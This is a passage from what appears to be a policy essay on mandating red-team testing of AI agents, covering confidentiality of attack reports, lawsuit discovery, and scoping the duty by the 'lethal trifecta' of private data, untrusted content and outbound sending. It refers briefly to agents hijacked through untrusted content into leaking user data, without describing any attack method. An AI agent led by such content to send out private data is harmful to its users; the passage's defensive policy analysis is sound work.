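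Confidentiality is easier to manage. A regulator that collected every report would hold a collection of working attacks, some on unfixed flaws, and would become a target. It could instead leave the attack texts with the companies and inspect them there. Illinois lets developers require much the same of auditors. Companies also worry that opponents in lawsuits will obtain the reports. After the US bank Capital One lost customer data in 2019, a court ordered it to hand over an outside firm's report on the breach. Companies that fear this may ask testers to put less in writing, so a mandate would need to specify what the report must contain.

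These objections are much stronger against a pass mark than against a duty to test, keep the original report and disclose its scope and open findings. Meeting that duty does not imply that the product is safe, and the report gives the authority something to examine after an incident. The state laws and the EU code are a poor model for deciding who should have this duty, because they select companies by computing power and, in the US, revenue, while what a hijacked agent can do to its users depends on its permissions. A law could instead apply to any agent with the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. That would cover the email assistant but not a chatbot with no tools, however large its model. A small company could avoid the duty by removing one of the three, for instance by letting the assistant draft messages but never send them or contact an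 outside address. Such a change would protect its users better than most tests.
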